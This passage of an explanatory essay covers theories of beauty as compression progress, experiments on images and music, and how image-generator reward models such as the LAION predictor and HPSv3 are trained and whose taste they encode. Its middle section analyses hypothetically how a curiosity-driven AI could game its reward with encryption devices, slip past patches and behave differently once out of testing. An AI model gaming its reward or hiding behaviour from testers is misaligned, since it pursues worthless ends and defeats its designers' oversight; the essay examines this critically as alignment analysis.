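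Results differ for other pictures. *Examining Complexity across Domains* used 96 photographs and found that file size correlated with rated complexity (up to 0.53) but with no other rating people gave. *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings* found little sign of an inverted U when a computer measured complexity. Beauty ratings rose more steeply with complexity once it was above average, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for short descriptions.

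A defender of Schmidhuber can reply that these experiments use the wrong compressor. The software that compresses the images has no information about what faces or dogs look like, so it can't use that information to save bits, as a person can. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to refute. If someone likes a picture with a large file, we can always suppose that they know a rule that makes it simple for them. To test the theory properly, researchers need to measure people's knowledge independently of their preferences.

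*Less is more* tries to get closer to human vision by replacing the file format with an artificial neural network trained to recognise objects. It used the network's activity to estimate how much energy the visual system would spend on each of 4,914 images. The more energy an image was estimated to need, the less people enjoyed looking at it. The ratings came from 1,118 people in Canada and the United States, so this is good evidence that people like images that are easy to process. It doesn't test whether they also enjoy learning, because the experiment estimated the energy needed to see each image but didn't measure any decrease in that energy as people learned.

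### Surprise in music

Music allows a more direct test, because a program can learn from a collection of songs and then calculate how probable each new chord is. A chord's surprise, measured in bits, rises as its probability falls. A probability of one half gives 1 bit of surprise, and a probability of one sixteenth gives 4.

In *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, listeners rated progressions from successful pop songs chord by chord. IDyOM, a program that estimates surprise from learned musical patterns, explained two to three times as much of the listeners' own surprise as the best program based on sound alone. With other factors at their average, chords were less pleasant when they were more surprising given those learned patterns (a coefficient of −0.314), and more pleasant when their sound differed more from the preceding music (0.188).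 These listeners seem to have liked chords that sounded fresh but followed rules they knew, a pattern that a formula counting only one kind of surprise would have missed.

The effect of surprise also depends on how sure listeners are about what is coming. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* summarises work by Cheung and colleagues, who calculated uncertainty and surprise for about 80,000 chords in pop songs. Chords gave the most pleasure when listeners had little idea what would come next and the chord was not very surprising, or when they felt sure and the chord was very surprising. So the same surprising chord may delight listeners in one song and annoy them in another.

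Brain scans offer some support for a link with learning. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* found that uncertainty and surprise had a combined effect on activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to reward. We might expect this pattern if people enjoy learning how a piece works. But the striatum responds to many kinds of reward, so we can't conclude from its activity that listeners were enjoying compression progress in particular.

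Expectation clearly affects how much people like music, and ease of processing affects how much they like pictures. There is much less evidence for Schmidhuber's central claim, because most of these experiments measure how complex or surprising something is, not how quickly people learn from it. The dog experiment comes closest to testing the claim directly, but its picture-order effect supports Brielmann and Dayan's mixture of ease and learning rather than learning alone.

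### Guessing what will be interesting

An observer can measure compression progress only after doing the learning, which is a practical drawback. Someone choosing a book, for example, has to guess how much it will teach them. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore redefine interestingness as expected future compression progress and ask whether past progress is a good guide to how much progress remains.

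Herrmann and Schmidhuber represent the observer's past experience and the new object as one string of zeros and ones. As the observer tries more complicated models, the shortest description it has found of the string usually stays the same length for a while and then drops. Each drop is a breakthrough. They prove that, under two of the three sets of assumptions they consider, the chance of another drop roughly halves with each extra bit of model complexity that the observer tries without success. That chance depends much more on how recent the last breakthrough was than on how big it was.

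The answer also depends heavily on which objects the observer is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three imaginary worlds:

- **Length Prior:** a monkey types the string itself, so short strings are the most probable.
- **Algorithmic Prior:** the monkey types a computer program, and the string is whatever the program produces. Strings with a hidden rule are much more common in this world.
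- **Speed Prior:** the monkey types programs again, but slow programs are less probable.

Suppose that the observer's best description has 121 bits and that it has tried every model of fewer than 100 bits, so at most 21 bits of improvement remain. By Herrmann and Schmidhuber's approximations, another breakthrough is about 20 times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior as under the Length Prior, and would save about 10.5 bits on average instead of 2. Expected progress is therefore about 105 times as great, although the observer has seen the same thing in both worlds. Under the Speed Prior, expected progress is close to zero, because any rule worth finding would probably have turned up already.

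The proofs involve running times far beyond any real computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran billions of short programs in three simple computing systems. Recent progress again predicted more progress, especially under the Algorithmic Prior, though the results under the Speed Prior were less pessimistic than in theory. The experiments used strings rather than works of art, but how well progress predicts more progress should depend on assumptions in art too. A visitor who expects paintings to contain hidden order has more reason to keep looking at a puzzling one than a visitor who expects random splashes.

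### The same formula for different observers

One advantage of Schmidhuber's formula is that an AI could keep the same definition of beauty for centuries while people's tastes changed, much as a cook can keep the rule "serve what the guests like" when the guests change. The formula would also predict some of the changes. For example, many Parisians may at first have found Impressionist paintings as hard to compress as random dabs of colour, and later have learned to see the order in them.

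But the formula's results change whenever an observer learns something, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves call interestingness "a moving target". The woman with the tiles finds them more beautiful after she discovers the rule and less interesting the next day. The results also differ between people, because a musician and a beginner need different numbers of bits to encode the same sonata, and between cultures. Tsimane' with little exposure to Western music are indifferent to consonance, which suggests that a simple frequency ratio is not enough to make a chord beautiful.

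Anyone using the formula as an alignment target would therefore have to decide whose knowledge it refers to. If it refers to each person's own knowledge, the AI has to find out what each person knows and keep up as they learn, which is at least as hard as asking them what they like. If it refers to an average person's knowledge, it will suit many people badly, as the average rating does for abstract art. If it refers to the AI's own knowledge, the AI will rate as beautiful whatever it can describe briefly and look for whatever it can still learn from, and people may not like either.

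## What would an AI that maximised compression progress do?

An AI that judged beauty by its own knowledge could end up pursuing things that people find worthless. The best-known example of such a goal is compression progress, the number of bits an observer saves by learning. Schmidhuber spoke about it at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference in New York about the future of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI alignment, thought it would go badly wrong as a goal for an AI.

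### The exchange in New York

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, recounts the exchange. Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep improving its compression of what it perceives. He expected such an AI to make art and to do science, since a law of nature sums up many observations in a short statement. During questions, Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead build devices that encrypt very regular data and then reveal the key.

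Such a device could work as follows:

1. The device picks a secret key at random. The AI leaves this to the device because it can't be surprised by a key it chose itself.
2. The device encrypts a million 1s and shows the AI the result, which looks like noise. The AI has to store every bit because it can't find a shorter description.
3. The device reveals the key.
4. The AI decrypts its record and finds a million 1s. It now needs only the key and a short description, so it has saved nearly a million bits.
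5. The device picks a new key and starts again.

The device's output looks just like white noise, which is boring under Schmidhuber's theory, but the AI knows that the key is coming. The AI would not tire of the device the way the woman in the earlier example tires of her tiles, because each new key lets it compress more data.

Yudkowsky told the story himself in a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He describes Schmidhuber's goal as "increasing the compression of environmental data", without mentioning gain over time. That omission matters because an AI that only wanted its data to be highly compressed could sit in a dark room. The device suits an AI that wants to keep making progress, which is what Schmidhuber's theory rewards.

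Both accounts come from Yudkowsky's side, and Schmidhuber's own writing is more cautious. In 2008 he wrote that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he presented curiosity as a way to help them do this. He does not seem to have published a reply to the encryption objection. In a later interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that attempts to ensure all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He expected users to give AIs many conflicting goals, and the survivors to define afterwards which values were good. His prediction may be a reason to doubt that any one goal will prevail, but it is not evidence about whether compression progress would be a good one.

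### A million bits from a 20-bit seed

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) gives a more exact version of the objection, which it credits to Steve Rayhawk. This version uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Without the seed, no observer with realistic computing time can tell a strong generator's output from true randomness (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

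In Rayhawk's version, a seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. Suppose that the seed has 20 bits and the generator's program takes another 1,000:

- Bits needed before learning the seed: 2²⁰ = 1,048,576
- Bits needed afterwards: 1,000 + 20 = 1,020
- Reward: 1,048,576 − 1,020 = 1,047,556

This is more than 1,100 times the 940 bits that the woman saved by working out her tiles. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the length of the sequence and roughly doubles the reward, so a 30-bit seed would give a reward of over a billion bits. Looks points out that most people would find the procedure very dull.

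Science and art could hardly match this. An AI can't save more bits than it has taken in, and here it saves 99.9% of them. To do much better, it would have to take in more data, which would give it a reason to build more devices and faster connections to them.

Yudkowsky's device is nearly the same thing, because many ciphers combine the message with a pseudorandom sequence, and if the message is all zeros, the encrypted version is that sequence.

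A 20-bit seed makes the arithmetic easy, but a computer could quickly find it by trying all of the roughly one million possible seeds. Real encryption often uses 256-bit keys. With a 256-bit seed and the same million-bit sequence, the reward would still be 1,047,320 bits, and no computer could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds.

### Charging for computing time

Looks examines whether measuring compression differently would remove the reward. Suppose first that an observer counts only the length of a description, not how long it takes to run. The observer can then describe the sequence as "try every seed until one gives these opening bits, then print the rest". The opening bits are about as long as the seed, so learning the seed saves nothing.

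Alternatively, the observer could add the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length, as in Schmidhuber's earlier speed prior. Trying every seed takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which adds n + log n bits. Printing the sequence from a known seed takes about 2ⁿ steps, which adds n bits. Learning the seed therefore saves only log n bits, or about 4.3 bits when n is 20.

The table compares the three cases for a 20-bit seed, leaving out the few bits needed for the search instructions.

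| What the AI counts | Before learning the seed | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, if it can't search the seeds | 1,048,576 | 1,020 | 1,047,556 |
| Length, if searching is free | 1,020 | 1,020 | 0 |
| Length plus the logarithm of running time | 1,044.3 | 1,040 | 4.3 |

Schmidhuber's theory is meant for observers with limited computing power, the case described in the first row. Adding a penalty for search time doesn't make the search feasible. With a 256-bit seed, the logarithm of the search time is only 264, so the penalty looks small, but the search would never finish. An AI that relies on descriptions it can use must store the million bits until it gets the key.

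Ignoring time would also remove rewards Schmidhuber wants to keep. Suppose the woman knows from the start that some short rule fits her tiles. She could describe them as "the pattern from the first short rule that matches the opening tiles", and working out the rule would then barely shorten her description. Similarly, a mathematician could describe a proof as the first one a search would find, and get no reward for finding it.

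### Weighting the data

Looks's own remedy is weighted compression progress, in which the AI multiplies the bits it saves on each piece of data by that data's importance and adds up the results. Pseudorandom sequences would have a weight of zero, while books and pictures of human faces would have positive weights. Looks thinks people's interest works this way too, and that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they come from bodily experience.

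This would stop Rayhawk's trick in its original form, but someone has to choose the weights. If designers set them by asking what people care about, they are relying on human judgement again, which a formula was supposed to make unnecessary. People from different cultures would presumably also choose different weights.

The weights can also be exploited. Suppose books have a high weight and the AI already has a copy of *Middlemarch*. A device could encrypt the novel, show the AI the result, and then reveal the key. The AI could then replace the encrypted text with a short note of the book and key. If the saving counts as progress on a book, the AI has earned a large reward without learning anything about literature. Designers could exclude encrypted books, but the AI might then have a device rearrange the letters by a secret rule. Yudkowsky expects patches in general to fail this way, because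 a capable AI will look for the best option that the patch doesn't cover.

Looks also thinks the formula leaves out good pacing, which people want. People tend to value a reward of size r that is t days away at roughly r ÷ (1 + t), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. For example, someone may prefer 8 units of pleasure in 11 days to 5 units in 10 days, since these are worth about 0.67 and 0.45 to them now. Ten days later, the same person prefers 5 units at once to 8 the next day, which are then worth only 4. A reader with such preferences might skip to the end of a detective novel and regret it. Looks suggests that people find art most rewarding when it stops them from using up the pleasure too early. An AI that counted only saved bits would have no reason to pace its art this way.

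*OMNI* (2023) takes a similar approach to Looks's, but uses a learned model instead of weights. It argues that formulas for novelty and diversity often produce bad results when an AI optimises them. For instance, the AI may produce many solutions that look different but are all trivial. *OMNI* instead uses large models, trained on human writing, to judge what people would find interesting. Such a model could easily classify the millionth encrypted file as dull. But the AI would then be pursuing what the model predicts people find interesting, so its behaviour would depend on how accurate those predictions are.

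### Keeping other rewards

Schmidhuber could reply that compression progress was never meant to be an AI's only reward. In his 2008 framework, an AI can also receive external rewards for tasks that people set. He reported experiments in which curiosity helped systems collect these rewards faster. But he admitted that he was ignoring the possibility of curiosity being harmful.

Whether external rewards solve the problem depends on how designers combine them with curiosity. Suppose an AI gets 1,000 points for building a bridge and 1 point for every million bits it saves. A device that completes one round per second, saving a million bits each time, would earn about 90,000 points a day, as much as 90 bridges. The designers could make each saved bit worth less, but the AI could build more devices.

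Giving external rewards strict priority would be safer. Schmidhuber describes a similar system, which pursues interesting data if there is no external reward or no known way to get more of it. Such an AI would not neglect a bridge to work on ciphers. But compression progress would then guide the AI only when it had no external reward to pursue or when its options were equally rewarded, and people's safety would depend on the external goal. The AI might also use land and electricity for its devices whenever the external goal gave it no reason not to.

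### Does it take an extreme maximiser?

Another possible reply is that only a machine that cared solely about maximising one number would behave like this. People enjoy learning, and some enjoy codes, but hardly anyone spends their life encrypting 1s, because people get tired and have other things to do. *Missing the weird alternative* similarly distinguishes an agent that pursues a goal "as a hobby" from one that chooses every action by how much it advances the goal. If an AI liked compression progress only as a hobby, Yudkowsky's device would probably be harmless.

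The strength of the drive matters, as the reply says, but this trick needs much less power than many imagined AI disasters. An AI would need technology far beyond ours to cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, another of Yudkowsky's examples, but it could encrypt a file with a few lines of code. An AI with only a moderate drive to save bits might therefore use the trick as the easiest way to save a lot of them. Even weak systems can seek out worthless data, as Schmidhuber's 1990 programs did with noise.

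Arbital considers designing AIs that settle for a good enough result, which it calls mild optimisation. This would reduce the pressure to find extreme options, but the device could easily pass whatever threshold the designers set. A stricter alternative is to let the AI choose only from approved activities, such as painting and running experiments. That would probably keep it away from the device, but people would have to decide in advance which activities are worthwhile.

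Testing might not reveal the problem either. An AI that can only look at pictures during testing will look for interesting ones, and its designers may conclude that it has good taste. It could start making ciphers once it can write and run its own programs.

### Other formulas for beauty

Arbital describes the general mistake with two quantities, U for the formula's score and V for what the designer values. The designer thinks of several things an AI could do and sees that the one with the highest U, such as making art, also has a high V. But the AI has more options than the designer thought of, and one of them may have a higher U and a much lower V. So besides showing that art scores well on the formula, the designer has to show that no worse option scores higher.

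*Missing the weird alternative* suggests that designers overlook such options because people naturally search for plans they would like themselves. The article acknowledges that this can't be the whole explanation, since chess players can look for moves that would suit their opponents. Designers may need to make the same deliberate effort when they imagine what an AI would do.

Other formulas for beauty also reward results we don't want. An AI that used Birkhoff's formula to choose among polygons would make squares. Brielmann and Dayan's formula, which combines ease of processing with learning, is harder to exploit by repeating one object, because people stop learning from it. But an AI could still keep things easy to process by making people's surroundings so uniform that nothing was unfamiliar.

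An AI could also aim at people's compression progress instead of its own. It would have little use for encryption, since nobody can memorise a million random-looking bits. But it might hide simple facts from people so that they always had more to learn.

Finzi and colleagues' measure, epiplexity, comes closer to excluding Rayhawk's trick. It counts the structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn from data and leaves out whatever still looks random. On this measure, the 20-bit seed and its generator would add only about 1,020 bits, because the million bits the AI no longer has to store don't count as structure. But simple programs can generate a lot of structure. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules for switching squares on and off produce shapes that travel across the grid. An AI that maximised epiplexity might fill its computers with such games. Finzi and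 colleagues propose the measure for choosing training data, and say a high score doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a particular task.

None of this refutes Schmidhuber's theory of human taste. A person who learns the seed doesn't experience a saving of a million bits, because they never memorised those bits. Compression progress could explain why people enjoy a fugue and still be a terrible goal for a machine with a much larger memory.

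The objection also doesn't prove that every formula must fail. Arbital's broader case is that human values are complicated, so a simple formula is as unlikely to capture them as a 1,000-byte program is to reproduce *Hamlet*. This analogy is plausible, but it applies less clearly to a large model that learns from people how to score things. Arbital warns that such a model could still give its highest score to something nobody foresaw.

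## How are machines taught to score beauty?

The makers of image generators usually train a model on people's judgements of pictures rather than use a formula for beauty. The model commonly predicts either the average rating of a single image or which of two images someone will choose.

### Predicting a rating

The best-known aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes training it to predict how much people said they liked an image, from 1 to 10. It works as follows:

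1. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, turns the image into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists.
2. The program rescales the list so that the squares of the numbers add up to 1.
3. A small network combines the numbers into one score.
4. During training, the program compares this score with the average human rating and adjusts the small network to shrink the squared difference.

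The small network has five layers, but the code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* leaves out the non-linear steps that normally separate layers. Without them, five layers can do no more than one, so the score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant. For example, if an embedding had only two numbers, 0.8 and 0.6, with weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of 5, the score would be 5 + 2.4 − 1.2 = 6.2.

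In a weighted sum, each number's effect doesn't depend on the others. So the predictor can learn that people like fog in mountain scenes but not in wedding photographs only if CLIP's numbers already reflect that combination. Much of its skill therefore comes from CLIP rather than the ratings. Schuhmann also tried networks with non-linear steps, and some predicted the ratings slightly better. He kept the weighted sum because he thought the images it ranked highest looked better.

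### Predicting a choice

Asking people to choose between two images avoids the problem of harsh raters, because even a harsh rater has to pick one. Developers usually show two images made from the same prompt, the text that tells the generator what to draw.

They then fit the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of images A and B, the formula is:

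P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

| A's lead over B | Chance that someone prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty across all comparisons, so images that people tend to choose end up with higher scores.

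The predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 points to every image's score would leave every prediction the same, so a score of 8 is meaningful only relative to other images' scores.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes each image has a quality that doesn't depend on what it is compared with. This assumption can fail when tastes differ. For example, a third of people might rank three pictures A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds would then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this circular pattern, so the best the model can do is score all three equally and predict 50% for each pair.

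Some developers have gone back to ratings. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, trained one scoring model on comparisons and another on ratings from 1 to 5, then used each to train an image generator. The rating model estimates the probability of each rating and uses the weighted average as the score, so a 10% chance of a 3, a 60% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5 give 4.2. In their sample images, the generator trained with the rating model produced finer texture and fewer defects. Xu and colleagues credit the ratings, which record how good an image is and not just which of two is better. But the raters' instructions also differed, because those comparing pairs had to consider prompt fit first and aesthetic appeal last, while those giving ratings judged only visual quality and realism.

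### From ImageReward to the models of 2026

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, all from 2023, established the comparison method for images. They adapted CLIP or a similar model called BLIP. HPSv3, from 2025, instead uses a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The table shows how often each model picks the same image as people on HPSv3's test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

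| Model | Year | Human comparisons collected | Starting model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | 137,000 | BLIP | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 2023 | 584,000 | CLIP | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | 798,000 | CLIP | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL | 76.9% |
| DiNa-LRM | 2026 | none of its own; about 800,000 of HPSv3's | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.0% |
| HPSv3++ | 2026 | 212,000, in addition to HPSv3's | Qwen3-VL | 86.7% |

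The LAION predictor gets 59.9% on the same test. The table probably exaggerates the progress, because the later models learned from images and raters like those in the test. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on ImageReward's own test rose only from 65.1% for ImageReward to 66.8% for the HPSv3 model, which learned from more than eight times as many comparisons.

HPSv3 also estimates how uncertain each score is. If two images differ by 1 point on average but each score has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring image falls from 73% to about 68%. This makes the model less likely to make confident predictions about pairs that annotators may have judged carelessly or disagreed on.

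Scoring models also go out of date, a weakness that *HPSv3++* (2026) addresses. HPSv3 sometimes underrates images from newer generators because it was trained mostly on images from older ones. For HPSv3++, annotators therefore compared six images per prompt from one recent generator, and they judged prompt fit and aesthetic quality separately.

VisionReward (2024) breaks a judgement into many yes-or-no questions about an image and adds up the weighted answers. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), UnifiedReward 2.0 learns from both ratings and comparisons, and also covers image editing and video.

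Developers can also ask a general vision-language model which image is better, without training it specially for the task. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to compare images for prompt fit and aesthetics, with ties allowed. The model compares each pair twice, once in each order, because such models may favour whichever image comes first. An image's score is its win rate within its group, so one that beats three of the four others gets 0.75. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also swaps the order, and gives the judge a fixed list of seven criteria, of which the closest to beauty is overall quality. Such judges are convenient, but their preferences come from general training that nobody designed to represent human taste in pictures.

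*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiNa-LRM, a scorer built from an image generator. Most generators start with random noise and remove it in steps, working on a compressed version of the picture. A network that can do this has already learned a lot about what pictures look like, so Liu and colleagues attached a small scoring network to its internal features. The scorer rates partly noisy images and treats its comparisons as less certain when there is more noise. By their formula, a lead of 0.1 points implies a 76% chance of being preferred for clean images but only 55% at the noise level they normally use. Its average accuracy on four tests was 71.5%, against 74.8% for HPSv3, but it halved the peak memory needed for a training step and cut the computation for scoring by 71%.

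### How often people agree with each other

An accuracy of 65% is better than it sounds, because people often disagree about the same pairs. In the table, the human figure for Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's dataset, is how often outsiders correctly guessed the original user's choice.

| Dataset | Agreement between people | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 68.0% | 70.5% |
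| HPSv2 | 78.1% | 83.3% |

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) call PickScore superhuman at predicting which image a user will prefer. The people they compared it with were their friends and colleagues, who did not know what the user had hoped to get from the prompt. Random guessing would score 56.8%, because the test gives half a point when only the user or the guesser calls a tie. The LAION predictor scored the same.

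*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) also reports that one person matched the averaged ranking of a group 85.0% of the time, slightly more often than the HPSv2 model, which matched it 83.3% of the time. So a model can predict another person's preferences better than one person can without being better than that person at predicting the group's.

Agreement also depends on which images people compare. People agreed with each other 93% of the time when one image came from GLIDE, a weak early generator, and the other from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 62% of the time when the two generators were of similar quality. HPSv2's test includes many pairs of unequal quality, which helps explain why its figures are higher than ImageReward's.

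A model can match people's choices more often than people match each other's. If 78% of people prefer picture A to picture B, two people chosen at random will agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66), but a model that always predicts A will be right for 78% of people. By the same calculation, ImageReward's 65.3% agreement rate implies that a model that gives everyone the same answer could match at most about 78% of individual choices on such pairs. For HPSv2's pairs, the limit is about 87%.

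Only information about the individual could raise this limit, as with the average ratings of abstract art. How much that information could help depends on how often people would repeat their own choices, which none of these figures measure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually hard to tell whether a disagreement in their data comes from noise or from different aesthetic standards.

### Filtering, ranking and training

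The oldest of the three main uses is filtering training data to remove most low-scoring images before a generator is trained on it. Schuhmann ran the LAION predictor on 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on those. Only 625,000 scored 6.5 or more, which is about one image in 3,800.

An aesthetic predictor's scores can also influence later scoring models. To get good photographs for HPSv3's dataset, Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to keep the top 10% in each category. People then compared images, but the only photographs they saw were ones the predictor had scored highly.

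Developers can also rank a generator's outputs without changing the generator. Kirstain and colleagues generated several images per prompt, varying the random noise and the wording, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and to the LAION predictor's pick 85.1% of the time. Ma and colleagues also added noise to the best image, generated new versions from it and chose again. The average HPSv3 score rose from 11.59 to 12.84 over four rounds, but this is weak evidence of improvement because HPSv3 also chose the images. Better evidence is that people preferred the results to those of the same procedure using ImageReward to choose 87% of the time, though the test used only 100 images with their prompts.

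Ranking wastes computation because the developer discards most of the images. The third use is to supply a reward for training, which changes the generator so that its first attempt tends to score higher. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, did this by calculating how small changes to the generator would affect the score, then making changes that raised it. They scored images near the end of the noise-removal process because earlier scores could not reliably separate good images from bad ones. People preferred the resulting images to the original generator's about 59% of the time.

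In a common method in 2026, the generator makes several images for each prompt and the reward model scores them. The training program subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so scores of 3, 4 and 5 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. It then makes images like the one that scored 5 more likely and images like the one that scored 3 less likely. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL used this method with separate rewards for prompt fit, aesthetics and portraits, and the portrait reward favours attractive faces. The generator gained 78 points on a public leaderboard that uses the Elo system from chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, and a lead of 78 points means that people should prefer the new version about 61% of the time.

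Ranking images requires only their order, but training a generator also depends on the gaps between scores, because they determine how strongly each image affects the generator. Errors in the scores also matter more in training because of the risk of over-optimisation. Filtering with a fixed cut-off requires scores with a fixed meaning, such as points on a ten-point scale, which comparisons alone don't provide.

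### What one number leaves out

Like the average ratings of the bull terrier and the farm, a Bradley–Terry score can hide how much people disagree. A 73% chance of preferring A could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards A, or that 73% of people always choose it and the rest never do.

The original votes often show how voters' ratings differed. The photographs used to train the LAION predictor had about 210 ratings each, but training used only the average. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) notes that the photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. An earlier predictor, NIMA, learned the whole distribution of votes, as *Self Supervised Multi Task Pretraining Improves Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2021) explains. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that instead learns a separate reward for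 each of 631 frequent users of Pick-a-Pic.

Some developers remove disagreement from their data on purpose. HPSv3's training pairs had nearly unanimous votes, except for those based on choices by users of the generator Midjourney. Ma and colleagues give the threshold for agreement as 90% in one place and 95% in another. For HPSv3++, two AI judges checked the human labels, and the developers dropped any label that both judges disagreed with. This cut the aesthetic comparisons from 164,000 to 117,000. It probably removed many mistakes, but it would also have removed sincere choices that both judges disagreed with. One of the judges was HPSv3, so the old model's judgments affected which labels the new one learned from. The test pairs went through the same filter, so the new model's 79.1% accuracy on aesthetic quality is higher than it would be on unfiltered choices.

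The score also leaves out people's reasons, so a low score doesn't show whether they disliked the colours, the subject or a badly drawn hand. In *VILA Learning Image Aesthetics From User Comments With Vision Language Pretraining*, Ke, Ye and colleagues (2023) argue that ratings oversimplify what people perceive, and train a model on written comments instead. Newer scoring models can write out some reasoning before they give a score, but that reasoning may be plausible without matching people's reasons.

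Ratings can also mean different things. The photographs in the LAION predictor's training data came from themed contests, where voters judged how well an entry suited a topic such as skyscapes. People rated the other images without a theme. Taylor and colleagues point out that training treated both kinds of rating as the same measurement. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks, so the predictor may have learned to mark down gloomy subjects as well as bad pictures.

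Preference models mix beauty with prompt fit and technical quality, in proportions that depend on the annotators' instructions. Wu and colleagues told annotators to prefer an attractive, clear image to a badly distorted one, even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. In their example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a good picture of a cat with elf ears should beat a blurry, deformed picture that follows the prompt more closely. Xu and colleagues' annotators for the Qwen comparisons had to put prompt fit first, so they might have chosen the deformed picture. Both sets of choices count as human preferences, but training a generator on one would produce different behavior from training it on the other.

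Labeling prompt fit and aesthetic quality separately helps. HPSv3++ predicts choices about prompt fit more accurately than choices about aesthetic quality (88.1% against 79.1%), as we would expect if people disagree more about beauty than about whether a picture matches its prompt. But its "aesthetic quality" label still covers realistic texture, plausible anatomy and consistency with the laws of physics, so a cubist portrait could score lower than an ordinary photograph.

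## Whose taste do the scoring models hold?

A scoring model gets its taste from the people who rated its training images, and few developers say much about who those people were. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the history of the LAION predictor from code, datasets and old posts. To document one of its three training sets, they needed an unlisted YouTube video that they found in LAION's public chat server.

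### Photographers, enthusiasts and 18 volunteers

The predictor learned from 428,632 images.

| Training set | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Users of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| SAC | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

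The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87.4% of the ratings in SAC. Its documentation warns that most participants probably lived in the United States or Europe and that their taste would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". LAION-Logos was meant to help the predictor judge images that contain text.

Schuhmann included each set once because he liked the results best that way. An image with one vote therefore counted as much as a photograph with 210. The two smaller sets make up 40% of the training images, and most of their images have only one vote. Individual tastes largely cancel out in an average of 210 votes, but much less in single votes that mostly come from the same 50 people.

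### What passed at the Metropolitan Museum

To find out what the predictor had learned, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177, or about one in 1,400, scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality in computer vision research. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai made 32 of them and Hiroshige 23. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic or Egyptian work reached the cut-off.

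Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", meaning that the predictor scores the world's art by white, Western taste. They see the Japanese prints as consistent with this, because Western artists have long been fascinated by Asian art. But they acknowledge that the predictor may also score flat, figurative pictures higher than objects, and the museum's departments hold very different numbers of each.

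| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
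| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
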